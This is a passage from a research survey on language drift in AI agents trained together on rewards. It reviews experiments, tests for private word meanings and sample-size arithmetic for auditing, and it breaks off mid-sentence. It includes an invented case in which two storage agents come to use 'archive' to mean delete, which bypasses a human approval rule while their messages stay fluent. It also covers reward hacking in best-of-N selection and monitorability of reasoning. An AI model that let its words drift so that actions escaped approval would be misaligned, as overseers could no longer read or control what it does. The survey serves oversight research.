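| Captioning model, most probable words | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Captioning model, best of 20 samples | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Reward finetuning, no KL term | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Reward finetuning with KL term | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Multitask learning, captions weighted 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Multitask learning, captions weighted 1 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Product of experts, $\lambda_s = 0$ | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
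| Product of experts, $\lambda_s = 1$ | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Noisy channel | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Reward finetuning trains the captioning model first and then lets the game reward change all its weights. The KL term is a penalty that grows as the tuned model's word probabilities move away from the original model's, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Multitask learning trains on captions and game reward at the same time. (It has nothing to do with Jacob and colleagues' multitask training, in which one listener plays several games.)

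With 400 judgments, a success rate $p$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/400}$, which is 0.02 when $p$ is 0.8. The difference between two speakers has a standard error of nearly 0.03, so a gap should be at least about 0.06 to be reliable. The noisy channel therefore helped people more than the captioning model, 0.86 against 0.78, and the researchers' significance test also found this difference significant. The two product-of-experts speakers, at 0.81 and 0.78, are not reliably different from the captioning model. The noisy channel's lead of 0.05 over the better of them is borderline.

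All four speakers whose captioning weights changed during reward training did worse with people than the captioning model did before that training. The gaps range from 0.07 to 0.16, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation. The KL term raised people's success from 0.62 to 0.69, still below the captioning model's 0.78. These comparisons are also uncertain because the researchers collected judgments on the finetuned and multitask speakers in a different session from those on the captioning model and the rerankers, and because the standard errors do not include differences between training runs.

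The joint listener's success predicted human success poorly. The multitask speaker with the lower caption weight had the highest joint-listener score in the table, 0.94, but people understood it only 0.71 of the time. The noisy channel had one of the lowest scores with its joint listener and the highest with people. The fixed listener's scores were much closer to the human results, within 0.02 for six of the nine speakers, although its score for the finetuned speaker with the KL term was 0.08 too high.

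### What the drift scores measured

The product-of-experts reranker with $\lambda_s = 0$, which ignores the caption probability when choosing a sentence, wrote "the tent is in the tree". For the same pair of pictures, the version with $\lambda_s = 1$ wrote "mike and jenny are sitting on the ground" and the noisy channel wrote "jenny is wearing a funny hat", both of which fit the target. So the study's clearest example of semantic drift comes from a speaker that uses a trained reranker to choose among a frozen model's sentences, in the version with the weakest tie to the picture.

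To indicate how common such messages were, the study gives averages for the two log-probabilities and for the share of a message's words that also appear in human captions of the target. The second-to-last column in this table, the difference between the two log-probabilities, does not appear in the paper.

| Speaker | $\log p(m)$ | $\log p(m \mid \text{image})$ | Difference | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
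| Captioning model, most probable words | −8.63 | −7.72 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Reward finetuning with KL term | −11.75 | −10.78 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Multitask learning, captions weighted 0.1 | −18.08 | −19.67 | −1.59 | 0.78 |
| Multitask learning, captions weighted 1 | −10.68 | −10.64 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Product of experts, $\lambda_s = 0$ | −10.18 | −8.79 | 1.39 | 0.71 |
| Product of experts, $\lambda_s = 1$ | −8.95 | −7.94 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
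| Noisy channel | −10.02 | −8.59 | 1.43 | 0.76 |

All three rerankers score slightly below the captioning model on $\log p(m \mid \text{image})$, which Lazaridou and colleagues read as a sign of semantic drift. But they fall further below it on $\log p(m)$, because their sentences are rarer, as one would expect of a speaker that looks for distinguishing details. After subtracting $\log p(m)$, the rerankers' sentences are as informative about their pictures as the plain captions, or somewhat more so. The subtraction is rough, since the two scores come from separately trained models that may not be equally accurate. Word overlap barely changed for the speaker with the tent in the tree, at 0.71 against 0.73.

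The evidence for semantic drift in the rerankers therefore rests on examples, with no count of how common they were. The averages do not show a large effect, though they could easily hide one limited to a few words. The difference column shows a stronger sign of drift in the multitask speakers, but one of them also wrote broken sentences, which lower both scores.

The scores carried some information about how well people would do. Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether scores differed between the messages people understood and the ones they misunderstood. Word overlap differed significantly for six of the nine speakers, $\log p(m)$ for three, and $\log p(m \mid \text{image})$ for none. Across speakers, the captioning model and the three rerankers had the highest log-probabilities, and people also understood them best. Among those four, however, a better score did not mean better understanding.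 Raising $\lambda_s$ from 0 to 1 improved both log-probabilities and the word overlap, but people's success was no better, at 0.78, down from 0.81. The noisy channel scored worse on both log-probabilities than the product of experts with $\lambda_s = 1$, but people understood it better by 0.08.

### Training against a listener that stays fixed

If private codes develop only when the listener adapts, freezing the listener should help prevent them. Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four speakers using rewards from the fixed listener.

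| Speaker | People, after joint training | Fixed listener, after training with it | People, after training with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward finetuning with KL term | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Multitask learning, captions weighted 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Product of experts, $\lambda_s = 0$ | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Noisy channel | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

People understood the finetuned speaker better than before by 0.06, and the product of experts by 0.05. If these figures are also based on 400 judgments each, both gains are just under two standard errors. The noisy channel had little room to improve, and the multitask speaker did not improve.

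The fixed listener also became a less reliable stand-in for people once speakers trained on it. When it had only graded the product-of-experts speaker, it matched people at 0.81. After it supplied the reward, it reached 0.93 and people reached 0.86. For the multitask speaker, the gap grew from zero to 0.12. The speakers had evidently learned messages that worked better for this listener than for people. The noisy channel showed almost no gap, which counts in favor of a reranker that has to estimate the listener's choice between the pictures.

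### When every candidate is a true sentence

To test whether a pair could develop private readings without any false sentences, Lazaridou and colleagues removed the captioning model and let the product-of-experts reranker choose among the captions that people had written for the target, up to five per picture. A choice among five captions can convey at most 2.3 bits, which is still more than the game needs. The messages were now as fluent and accurate as human captions, so any remaining gap between the trained listener and people had to come from how the agents used true sentences.

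In the main experiments, the researchers kept the image network, which converts pictures into numbers, frozen during reward training. In this test they unfroze it step by step, and the listener learned alongside the speaker throughout.

| Parts that learned from the game | Joint listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Reranker and the speaker's image network | 0.92 | 0.90 |
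| Reranker and both agents' image networks | 0.96 | 0.88 |

With only the reranker learning, people did better than the trained listener. Their success rate of 0.92 was also higher than with any speaker that wrote its own sentences. As more parts learned, the listener's success rose by 0.08 and people's fell by 0.04. The fall is slightly less than two standard errors, so it could be chance. The 0.08 gap between the listener and people in the last row is less likely to be chance, because it is more than four times its standard error, assuming the listener's figure comes from the same 1,000 pairs as before.

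In this setting, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat" about a picture when the distractor also showed the hat. Retraining the image networks probably matters because both agents can then become sensitive to picture features that no caption mentions, and can develop a convention based on them. Lazaridou and colleagues call the result pragmatic drift and consider it the most severe kind. It is also the kind that checking each sentence against its picture will always miss, because the sentences are true.

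The test does not show how often this happened when the rerankers used their own candidates and the image networks stayed frozen. In that setting, the product-of-experts speakers had a gap of 0.11 to 0.13 between their own listener and people, and false or odd sentences could explain part of that gap.

### Selection with larger models

Developers now use the same procedure with much larger language models, under the name best-of-$N$ sampling. A model writes $N$ answers, and a reward model, trained to predict how good an answer is, chooses one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the reward model's role here as reranking, and warns that a larger $N$ makes it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's errors. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that as selection becomes stronger, true quality can rise steadily, fall from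 the start, rise and then fall past some threshold, or fall and then recover.

In Andreas and Klein's program, people's success rose from 66% with one sample to 75% with 10, 83% with 100 and 85% with 1,000. The listener model's errors evidently did not outweigh the benefit of a wider search, at least up to 1,000 samples.

Fried, Ou and Krojer (2023), in *Pragmatic Inference with a CLIP Listener for Contrastive Captioning*, applied the idea at every word instead of to whole sentences. Their program multiplies a captioning model's probability by the score of CLIP, a frozen model that matches texts with pictures, and keeps the best partial captions as it goes. They use the term "codebooking" for captions that a model listener can use and people cannot. To guard against it, they measured success with people and with ALBEF, a differently built model trained on other data. When they set each method's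 balance to maximize ALBEF's success, people found their program's captions 11% to 15% easier to interpret correctly than those from earlier methods. With these settings, the earlier methods produced captions so disfluent that they misled people, so tuning on an independent model had still led to settings that were bad for human readers.

Training a speaker model on the selected sentences changes how it writes from then on. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) trains a speaker based on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The speaker samples four descriptions of a picture, a model listener guesses the picture from each, and the training favors the shortest description that led to a correct guess. In repeated games with people, messages about photographs became 41% shorter over a game while success rose by 16%. People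 could follow the shortened messages partly because the game showed them the target after each guess, so they learned the speaker's usage as it formed. Someone who read only a late message would not have that help.

*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (Wright and Suhr, 2026) uses a reward to finetune the speaker's own weights, with a KL penalty that keeps the speaker near its starting point. A speaker rewarded for a machine listener's success raised people's accuracy from 75.2% to 86.0%. Another, rewarded only for the words up to the moment when the listener first found the target, shortened its messages to two words on average, and people's accuracy fell to 66.8%. Wright and Suhr also combine accuracy and brevity into a distance from human-written descriptions, where 0 is human level and the original model scores 1.41. The two-word speaker improved to 0.99 with a different machine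 listener, but with people it scored 1.49, worse than the original model. The two words may have been too vague for people, so this result does not show that any word had changed its meaning.

Other evidence favors using model listeners. *Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025) tuned explanations of bird pictures to a listener model and found, in a small study with five species, that the tuned explanations also helped people classify the birds more accurately.

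These experiments measure whether people picked the right object, not what particular words referred to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to checking content, but it tests whether claims are true, not what words mean. At each turn of a political conversation, a program sampled at least 12 replies and sent the one that a reward model rated most persuasive. With open-source models, this moved people's opinions by an extra 2.32 percentage points. Across the study, the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

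The average gain was much smaller, 0.63 points, for models that companies had already trained extensively. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that such models give more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. Reranking is limited in the same way because it can't choose a sentence that never appears among the candidates. Uniform candidates give a speaker less room for false sentences and fewer ways to signal through its choice. But a listener that keeps learning can still change how it responds to the sentences that remain.

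## What can hold a word to its meaning, and how to test it

To notice that a word has changed its meaning, a developer has to compare the message with something other than more text. A small experiment by Lu and colleagues suggests that this applies to human judges too. They asked 22 people to choose between pairs of English sentences from different versions of the French-to-English program in the translation game. People who saw only the English preferred the program as it was before reward training to two later versions, which had trained on the reward with safeguards against drift. They chose the original 69% of the time against one and 59% against the other. When people could also see the French sentence, they chose each later version over the original 60% of the time. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the original program writing correct English but translating less accurately. The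 preferences with the French in view rest on few comparisons and could be chance, but people who see only the English would be expected to miss inaccurate translations.

A developer can check a message against the object it describes, the response of a partner that has not adapted to the speaker, or what people wrote in the same situation. Each check can serve as a constraint during training or as a test afterwards. Using the same check for both weakens the test, because the speaker can learn to pass it without keeping its words accurate. This happened with Lazaridou and colleagues' fixed listener, which understood some speakers better than people did after those speakers had trained with it.

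### Checking words against objects

As a training constraint, this comparison adds a message-and-object score to the reward, as Lee and colleagues did with their visual grounding. As a test, it means tabulating each word against the things the speaker uses it for:

1. Keep a log of messages together with the objects they were about.
2. Label what each object shows, using people or the game's own records, never the speaker's description.
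3. For each kind of thing, count the words the speaker uses. For each word, count the things it is used for.
4. Make the same tables for a copy of the speaker saved before reward training, and look for entries that have moved.

Lu and colleagues did this for a single word in their five-property game. At first, the speaker used word 22 for the value it names in the assigned language. As reward training went on, the speaker used word 21 for that value more and more often, until word 21 had replaced word 22. The overall language score, which is the share of correct words, would hardly show this, because with 25 equally common words, getting one wrong every time lowers the score by only four points. Jacob and colleagues' table of units named and units built is the same kind of test applied to the listener.

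The comparison fails when no one can label the object. Checking whether a picture contains a tree is easy, but checking what an agent means by "a low-risk plan" is much harder. The comparison also fails when an automatic grader labels badly. Lu and colleagues measured meaning with a program that reads the English message and picks the matching photograph out of 20. With the translations made before reward training, it was right 21.9% of the time, well above the 5% expected from guessing, but a grader this weak could miss many changed words. Because it scores whole sentences, it may still pick the photograph of a child on a rock for "a punk sitting on a rock", since that photograph fits better than the other 19.

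True sentences with a private meaning pass this check altogether, so the listener needs a test of its own.

### Partners that have not adapted

A fixed listener is the simplest partner of this kind. Another approach is to let partners learn but give each agent several, in the hope that no private meaning will suit them all. Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues tried this in *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog* (2018) with two programs that talk about a photograph. The questioner sees only a caption, and the answerer sees the photograph. After each of ten questions and answers, the questioner guesses a list of numbers that describes the photograph. Both programs earn a reward when the guess gets closer to the truth.

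One questioner and one answerer learned from human conversations, then trained together on the reward. In a second version the questioner had three answerers, and in a third the answerer had three questioners. For each batch of photographs, the training procedure picked one of the three at random. Sixty-one people then ranked the conversations of these three systems and a fourth with no reward training, from 1 (best) to 4. For the relevance of the answers, the average rank was 2.09 without reward training, 3.77 for the single pair, 2.28 with three answerers and 1.84 with three questioners. The grammar rankings followed a similar pattern, and the systems with several partners kept a stable score on the photograph task.

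This is good evidence that several partners can keep a conversation intelligible, but weaker evidence that they keep single words to their meanings. The judges of answer relevance saw the photograph, so a badly wrong word could have lowered an answer's rank, but Agarwal and colleagues didn't check words one by one. All the copies also started from the same weights and played the same game for the same reward, so they could have drifted together. The color agents in Zhang and colleagues' study did roughly that, and their words were no closer to human use with thirty listeners than with one. Some of the benefit may also come from lighter training. The total training time was the same in every version, so each of three copies got about a third of it and had less opportunity to change.

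Partners that start from different random weights have more varied habits. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, trained 50 agents this way, then trained a new agent to imitate them all. The new agent played better with an English-speaking expert than a single agent trained the usual way, probably because it learned mostly what the 50 had in common. Taking a majority vote among the 50 worked better still, but it required running all 50.

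The same idea gives a test after training, in which a speaker's partner is replaced with one trained separately. The results form a grid called a cross-play matrix. *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines the entry $X_{ij}$ as the average reward when agent $i$ plays with agent $j$, and uses the matrix to find which agents in a group share a convention. The invented example below has three separately trained pairs and a listener that has learned only from human text. The figures are percentages of rounds won.

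| Speaker | Listener A | Listener B | Listener C | Human-text listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From pair A | 95 | 58 | 94 | 59 |
| From pair B | 57 | 95 | 58 | 90 |
| From pair C | 94 | 59 | 95 | 58 |

Pairs A and C each do well with the other's listener, although both have drifted from English in the same way. Only the last column shows this drift. Separately trained pairs might well make the same change if the task favors it. For example, an advantage for spearmen could lead many pairs to misread "build swordmen". The grid should therefore always include a partner that learned only from people.

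A drop in score with a new partner can also come from differences in skill, as it partly did in Jacob and colleagues' game, or from a convention about something other than words. In such a matrix for Lowe and colleagues' 50 agents, the agents did only slightly better with their own partners, but success varied considerably between pairings. To attribute a drop to a word, a tester has to look at the rounds in which agents used that word.

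### Swapping a word for a synonym

Testers can also keep the trained listener and change the message. In the earlier example of semantic drift, a listener that read "the ball is in the tree" picked the ground picture 92 times in 100. To find out whether "tree" is responsible, a tester sends the same listener "the ball is in the branches" with the same pictures:

1. Take messages that contain the word and write a version of each with a synonym in its place.
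2. Give the listener both versions, with the same choices, and compare how often it takes each action.
3. Repeat this with a copy of the listener from before reward training.
4. Replace the word with the one whose meaning it seems to have taken over, here "on the ground" for "in the tree", and see whether the listener's choice stays the same.

If the trained listener picks the tree picture for "branches" but the ground picture for "tree", and the older copy treats the two phrases alike, "tree" has acquired a private meaning. The older copy is needed because a listener may react oddly to "branches" only from having rarely seen the word. Substituting "on the ground" then shows what the new meaning is.

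A program can run this test on thousands of words without human readers. But the test covers only the listener, so it must be used with the table of what the speaker uses the word for. It also misses a change that has spread to the synonym. If a listener now treats both "red" and "crimson" as blue, swapping one for the other changes nothing. For words with no close synonym, such as unit names in a strategy game, the test has to substitute a short definition, which the agents may never have learned to read.

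### Returning to human examples

Human descriptions written for the same situation say directly what a word should mean there. Lowe and colleagues use the name supervised self-play for training that mixes updates from such examples with updates from the game reward. The simplest version adds the two losses,

$$L = L_{\text{game}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{human}},$$

where $L_{\text{human}}$ is low when the speaker gives high probability to what people wrote, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Other versions alternate between stretches of play and stretches of human examples. The reasoning is that English satisfies two constraints at once, since it agrees with the examples and it earns a high reward, so training on both should lead closer to English than training on either.

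In Lowe and colleagues' game with ten pictures to choose from, each stretch of play usually made the agents worse at English, and the next stretch of training on human examples brought them to a higher level than before. Using all the examples first and then playing did much worse than alternating, because the play undid some of what the agents had learned. Freezing the speaker during play helped slightly. Beginning with human examples worked better in every version than letting agents invent a code and correcting it afterwards.

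Lowe and colleagues studied what happens to words that no human example covers, using a game with ten values and ten words in which the examples covered four of the words. Agents that learned the examples first and then played gave each remaining value its own word. Agents that played first settled on a working code, but the examples then corrected only the words they included, so different words ended up standing for the same value. Learning the examples first is clearly better for the task, but it doesn't tie the other six words to what people mean by them. Those words can be paired with the six remaining values in 720 ways, all of which earn full reward, and only one matches the intended language.

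The examples also have to come from the right kind of text. In the translation game, the human examples are translated talks, while the programs play the game on photo captions. Lu and colleagues, in their paper on combining two of these methods, found that supervised self-play worked well at first but always collapsed after about 150,000 training steps. A larger $\alpha$ only postponed the collapse and lowered the task score. They also compared the directions in which the two losses pushed the speaker's weights. These directions were unrelated on average early in training, but began to oppose each other at the point of collapse. The mismatch between talks and captions may explain this, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the conflict caused the collapse.

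### Copying a teacher after a short round of play

Seeded iterated learning avoids human examples after the first stage. Lu and colleagues based it on iterated learning, a model of how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. Their version goes like this, starting with a speaker and listener that have learned from human text, called the students:

1. Copy both students. The copies are the teachers.
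2. Train the teachers together on the task reward for a limited number of steps, $k_1$.
3. Have the teacher speaker describe many objects, always writing its most probable word.
4. Train the student speaker to imitate these descriptions for $k_2$ steps. It never sees the reward.
5. Freeze the student speaker and train the student listener on the task reward, for another $k_2'$ steps, so that it can follow the new speaker.
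6. Go back to step 1 with the updated students.

In the five-property game, the agents learned from human-style examples of only 10 objects, played with 30 others, and were tested on about 3,100 they had never seen. With supervised self-play, as with training on the reward alone, the listener's task score was higher than the speaker's language score, so the listener was still succeeding despite some wrong words. Seeded iterated learning scored clearly higher on both measures. Supervised self-play also became unstable towards the end, possibly because the agents had memorized the 10 examples.

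The translation game is a harder test. The table shows averages over five training runs, each measured when its German was best. The English column measures overlap with human translations. The third column is a language model's average loss (lower means more fluent), and the last is the share of messages for which the grader picked the right photograph from 20.

| Training | German | English | Language-model loss | Right photograph |
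|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Only the listener learns | 22.02 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Reward alone | 27.11 | 14.50 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Supervised self-play, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 27.43 | 19.16 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| Supervised self-play, $\alpha = 1$ | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| Supervised self-play, $\alpha = 5$ | 24.64 | 30.84 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

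Seeded iterated learning gave the best German, ahead of every setting of $\alpha$, while keeping the English at its starting level. It improved on the original program in fluency, but the photograph score did not change, and supervised self-play did slightly better on that score. For preserving meaning, the human examples seem to have helped more than the teacher's. Each figure was taken at the point of best German, so the table would not show a later collapse.

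Both methods still produced fluent errors. For a caption about a woman and her violin, both wrote "a woman playing a piece on his violin". French uses the same word for "his" and "her" here, so this may be an ordinary translation mistake rather than a change in meaning, and one caption isn't enough to tell.

### When imitation discards a private meaning and when it copies one

Lu and colleagues propose that a student with limited time to learn picks up the regular parts of its teacher's language and misses the irregular ones. They found that in most rounds the student's English was more fluent than that of the teacher it had just imitated. When they stopped the repeated imitation after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary reward training, the language score fell sharply while the task score kept rising. The imitation had therefore been keeping the language from drifting.

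Part of the effect probably comes from having the teacher write only its most probable words, which erases a new habit if its probability is below one half and strengthens it if the probability is higher. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the student says "tree" for 1% of balls lying on the ground, and that a short round of reward training raises this to 20% in the teacher. "Ground" is still the teacher's most probable word, so every example it writes says "ground" and the new habit disappears. If a longer round raises the figure to 60%, every example says "tree", and the student moves towards saying "tree" for all of these balls.

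This fits Lu and colleagues' tests of how long each stage should last. The best $k_1$ was in the middle of the range. When the round of play was very short, imitation kept interrupting what the agents were learning, and when it was very long, the teacher had already drifted and the student copied the drift. They expected long imitation to be harmful too, but it was harmful when the student imitated the teacher's full probabilities and not when it imitated the teacher's most probable words. A student that imitates full probabilities would copy a habit with a 20% probability at roughly 20%, and the next teacher would start from there.

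The method therefore filters changes by how common and regular they are, without checking whether people would understand them. A speaker that has swapped "red" and "blue" everywhere is as regular as one that speaks English, and a student would learn its language just as easily. The filter has to remove a change before it becomes widespread, because each student starts from the previous one and the procedure never goes back to human text. Lu and colleagues tried resetting the student to the original program in every round, but the task score soon stopped improving.

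Lu and colleagues later combined the two methods by adding the human examples to the teacher's training. The teacher learns from $L_{\text{game}} + \alpha L_{\text{human}}$, and the student learns only by imitation. In the translation game, this avoided the late collapse, had a similar task score, and ended with the highest English score of the methods compared. It also gave human translations a higher probability than seeded iterated learning alone did, though not as high as supervised self-play did. Mixing human examples directly into the student's training data was less reliable, and its results depended heavily on the proportions.

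### Asking people to act on a message

A direct test of whether a word still has its human meaning is to have a person act on it. Brandizzi describes an early example from 2017, in which a speaker divided its training equally between captioning and the referential game, and people then worked out which picture its captions referred to 68% of the time. A figure like this covers all words at once. To test one word, the procedure has to be narrower:

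1. Collect messages that contain the word.
2. For each target, choose a distractor that differs from it only in what the word names.
3. Ask people to pick the target, and don't tell them whether they were right.
4. Give the trained listener the same messages and pictures and compare the choices.

The distractor matters because people are good at working around an odd word. Someone who reads "a punk sitting on a rock" will pick a picture of a child on a rock if the other picture shows a car. If the other picture shows an adult with a mohawk on the same rock, the choice depends on the word "punk". The test should give people no feedback because they learn a speaker's habits quickly, as Vaduguru and colleagues' participants did when the game showed them the target after each guess.

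If people choose wrongly and the trained listener chooses correctly, that is strong evidence of a private meaning. If both choose wrongly, the speaker has probably made a mistake. The test costs more than the others, and it assumes the readers know the field, since someone who has never heard of a computer mouse would also choose wrongly.

### How many messages to check

Reading a random sample of messages is the most natural way to audit agents, and it works badly for this purpose. In Lee and colleagues' example, the speaker wrote "punk" for "child" in 15 captions. The validation set of the caption collection used in this game contains 1,013 captions, according to Lu and colleagues. If the 15 come from a set of that size, about 1.5% of the messages carry the changed word, and the probability that a random sample of 50 misses all of them is

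$$\binom{998}{50} \Big/ \binom{1013}{50} \approx 0.47.$$

An overseer would have to read about 180 messages to bring the probability of missing every "punk" below 5%. Finding one would probably not be enough, because a single "punk" looks like a mistake, and the chance that a sample of 50 contains three or more is only about 3%.

Checking one kind of thing at a time is far more efficient. The human translator had written "child" in 35 captions, and 15 of these were changed. An auditor who reads five of the 35 at random has about a 5% chance of missing every changed caption, and one who reads ten has about a 0.1% chance.

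The same arithmetic applies to replacing the partner. If the new partner fails on every message with the changed word and succeeds as before on the rest, overall success falls by at most 1.5 points. With success at around 80%, it takes about 5,700 rounds with each partner for a difference that small to reach two standard errors. Among the 35 captions about children, success could drop by as much as 43 points, which is easy to see with one round per caption.

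Testing every word in Lazaridou and colleagues' 2,685-word vocabulary on ten messages each would take nearly 27,000 checks. If each word's test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 134 words that have not changed will be flagged, so a tester should check flagged words again on new messages. Many words are too rare to appear ten times in a log, so the tester has to make up objects that call for them. These words still need testing, because Lu and colleagues saw drift in rare words even with their safeguards. A word that has changed only in some contexts, such as "red" for shirts but not for fire engines, needs a separate test for each context.

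### Groups of language-model agents

Few published studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to apply these constraints or word-by-word tests to language models trained together on a shared reward. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) names language drift as a risk of tuning agents on rewards and lists possible remedies, including freezing some of a model's layers and penalizing divergence from the original model. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has current models play referential games and scores them only on success, so a pair that swapped the meanings of two words would still get a perfect score.

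The closest evidence on training comes from single models. Sullivan and Koller trained copies of the same model by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. When the task was new to the model, copies trained with different random seeds became less able to follow each other's language, which a partner swap is designed to detect. They also prove that a developer cannot limit drift during this kind of training without also limiting the reward the model can expect. The translation results do not contradict this. The safeguards there raised the task score by making training work better, but the score may still have fallen short of the best that any language could earn.

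Researchers have begun swapping partners between language models in games, mostly without joint training. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), which uses the card game Hanabi, teams that mixed Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini tended to score between what each model scored with copies of itself. Agents trained by reinforcement learning usually do much worse with unfamiliar partners. But language models can also fail to coordinate. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) found a gap between agents' scores with their own partners and with others, because the agents chose inconsistently between two workable strategies. Since this gap can exist before any joint training, a test for drift should measure it before and after.

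Some work uses "semantic drift" for a different problem. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the term describes a chain in which one agent interprets a product report, the next writes an advertisement from that interpretation, and a third polishes it, so that the final text no longer matches the report. Facts are lost, but every word can keep its ordinary meaning. Comparing the advertisement with the report would catch that loss, but it would not reveal whether two agents had agreed on a private use of "durable".

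*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* proposes the closest thing to a word-by-word test, in which agents test each other's use of terms. Restricting the agents to terms that passed reduced disagreement by 72% to 96% in simulations and by 51% with tuned language models. Having a person label some of the events used in these tests would also tie the terms to their human meaning.

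## What an overseer can conclude from a fluent message

Developers often count it as an advantage when agents talk to each other in ordinary language. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), which deals with agents in manufacturing, lists the practical benefit that a human supervisor can read their messages "without an additional decoding step". An overseer who relies on this reasons roughly as follows:

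1. The message is plain English.
2. So the agents use its words as English speakers do.
3. So I know what the agents are doing.

An overseer can see structural drift in the text because the messages stop being fluent. Semantic drift leaves messages fluent but changes what their words mean, so fluency doesn't show that the ordinary reading is correct. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes the general possibility that messages could stay "grammatically readable" while their effect depends on internal states that people do not recover from the text.

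The third statement can fail even when every word keeps its ordinary meaning, because the speaker may be lying or the listener may misunderstand. In an example from *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), one agent tells another to "set the counter", and the second agent sets the wrong one. An overseer would understand the order and still be wrong about which counter was set.

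### Why garbled text is the safer failure

An overseer who reads "it is camping camping" knows that the text is no longer informative, and can look at what the agents did or stop them. When a word in a fluent message has changed its meaning, the overseer keeps reading with the same confidence as before.

The two failures also differ in how much a fluent message counts against them. In an invented example, an overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that the agents have lost their grammar. Their messages would be fluent 10% of the time if they have, and 99% of the time if they haven't. By Bayes' rule, one fluent message lowers the chance of lost grammar to about 0.5%, and a second lowers it to about 0.05%.

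Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agents have swapped the meanings of two equally common words, such as "red" and "blue". Fluent messages are equally likely either way, so the chance is still 5% after ten thousand of them. Only a clue in the content, such as a mention of a blue fire engine, could change it.

### An order to archive

In an invented example, a company has two agents that manage its file storage. The planner decides what should happen to old files, and the operator carries out its orders. In ordinary usage, archiving files means copying them to cheap long-term storage and then removing the originals, while deleting them means removing them without keeping a copy. A person has to approve every deletion, but archiving needs no approval because the company can undo it.

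The company then trains the two agents together. They earn 1 if there is enough free disk space by morning and nobody reports a missing file the next day, and 0 otherwise. Copying is slow, so archiving finishes in time on only 90% of nights. An operator that skips the copy always frees the space in time, and someone reports a missing file the next day only 2% of the time. Skipping the copy therefore earns 0.98 on average, and archiving properly earns 0.90.

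At first the operator occasionally skips the copy by accident. Training makes this more common, much as a small advantage for spearmen could change how a listener responds to "build swordmen". The planner also starts to send "back up" for files that people will soon need and "archive" for files that nobody is likely to ask for the next day. The share of "archive" orders that leave no copy of the files rises from 1 in 100 before training to 95 in 100 afterwards.

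Suppose an overseer lets through the order "archive the 2023 invoices tonight," but the operator has come to use "archive" to mean "delete." The operator reports that it has archived 4,120 files and freed 38 gigabytes. The overseer can check both figures, and both are correct, but they don't show that the files were deleted. The company discovers this a year later, when an auditor asks for the invoices.

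Neither agent has deceived the other, because each uses "archive" as the other expects. The approval rule failed because it depended on the word "delete", which the planner no longer needs to have files deleted. Searching the log for "delete" would have turned up nothing unusual.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that evidence that a model's written reasoning is faithful does not establish that it is monitorable, or vice versa. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what actually drives the model's behavior, and monitorable if an outside monitor can use it to detect errors or misconduct. The paper deals with a single model's reasoning, but the distinction fits this case too. The planner's orders are faithful, since "archive" reflects what it wants done, but a monitor that takes the word in its English sense will miss the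 deletion.

The overseer still learns something from the order, because the files and time in it are correct. Likewise, people reading messages from Lazaridou and colleagues' reward-tuned speakers did much better than chance, although the speakers' own partners did better still. If 1% of the content words in a log have changed meaning, a message with five content words has a 95% chance of containing none of them, while a day's log with 500 content words will contain about five.

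Those averages assume any word is equally likely to change, which is doubtful. In the example, the reward favored a new meaning for "archive" and gave the agents no reason to change "invoices" or "tonight". If drift usually works this way, it will tend to affect words for actions whose full consequences the reward doesn't measure. Those are often the words an overseer most needs to understand.

### Drift in models trained on right answers

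The storage example needs two agents, but a reasoning model can fill both roles because it reads its own reasoning. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer. In the simplest version, which Sullivan and Koller analyze, the reward does not depend on the reasoning.

They write $x$ for the question, $z$ for the reasoning and $y$ for the answer. Human language is a probability distribution $P(z, y \mid x)$, which describes what people would write in response to the question, and the model is another distribution, $\pi(z, y \mid x)$. They define the model's language drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, averaged over questions:

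$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \sum_{z,y} P(z,y \mid x) \ln \frac{P(z,y \mid x)}{\pi(z,y \mid x)} \right].$$

Nobody can calculate $P$, but the proofs only require that it exists and gives every possible text some probability above zero. Sullivan and Koller use the definition to compare RLVR with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked examples. They prove three theorems:

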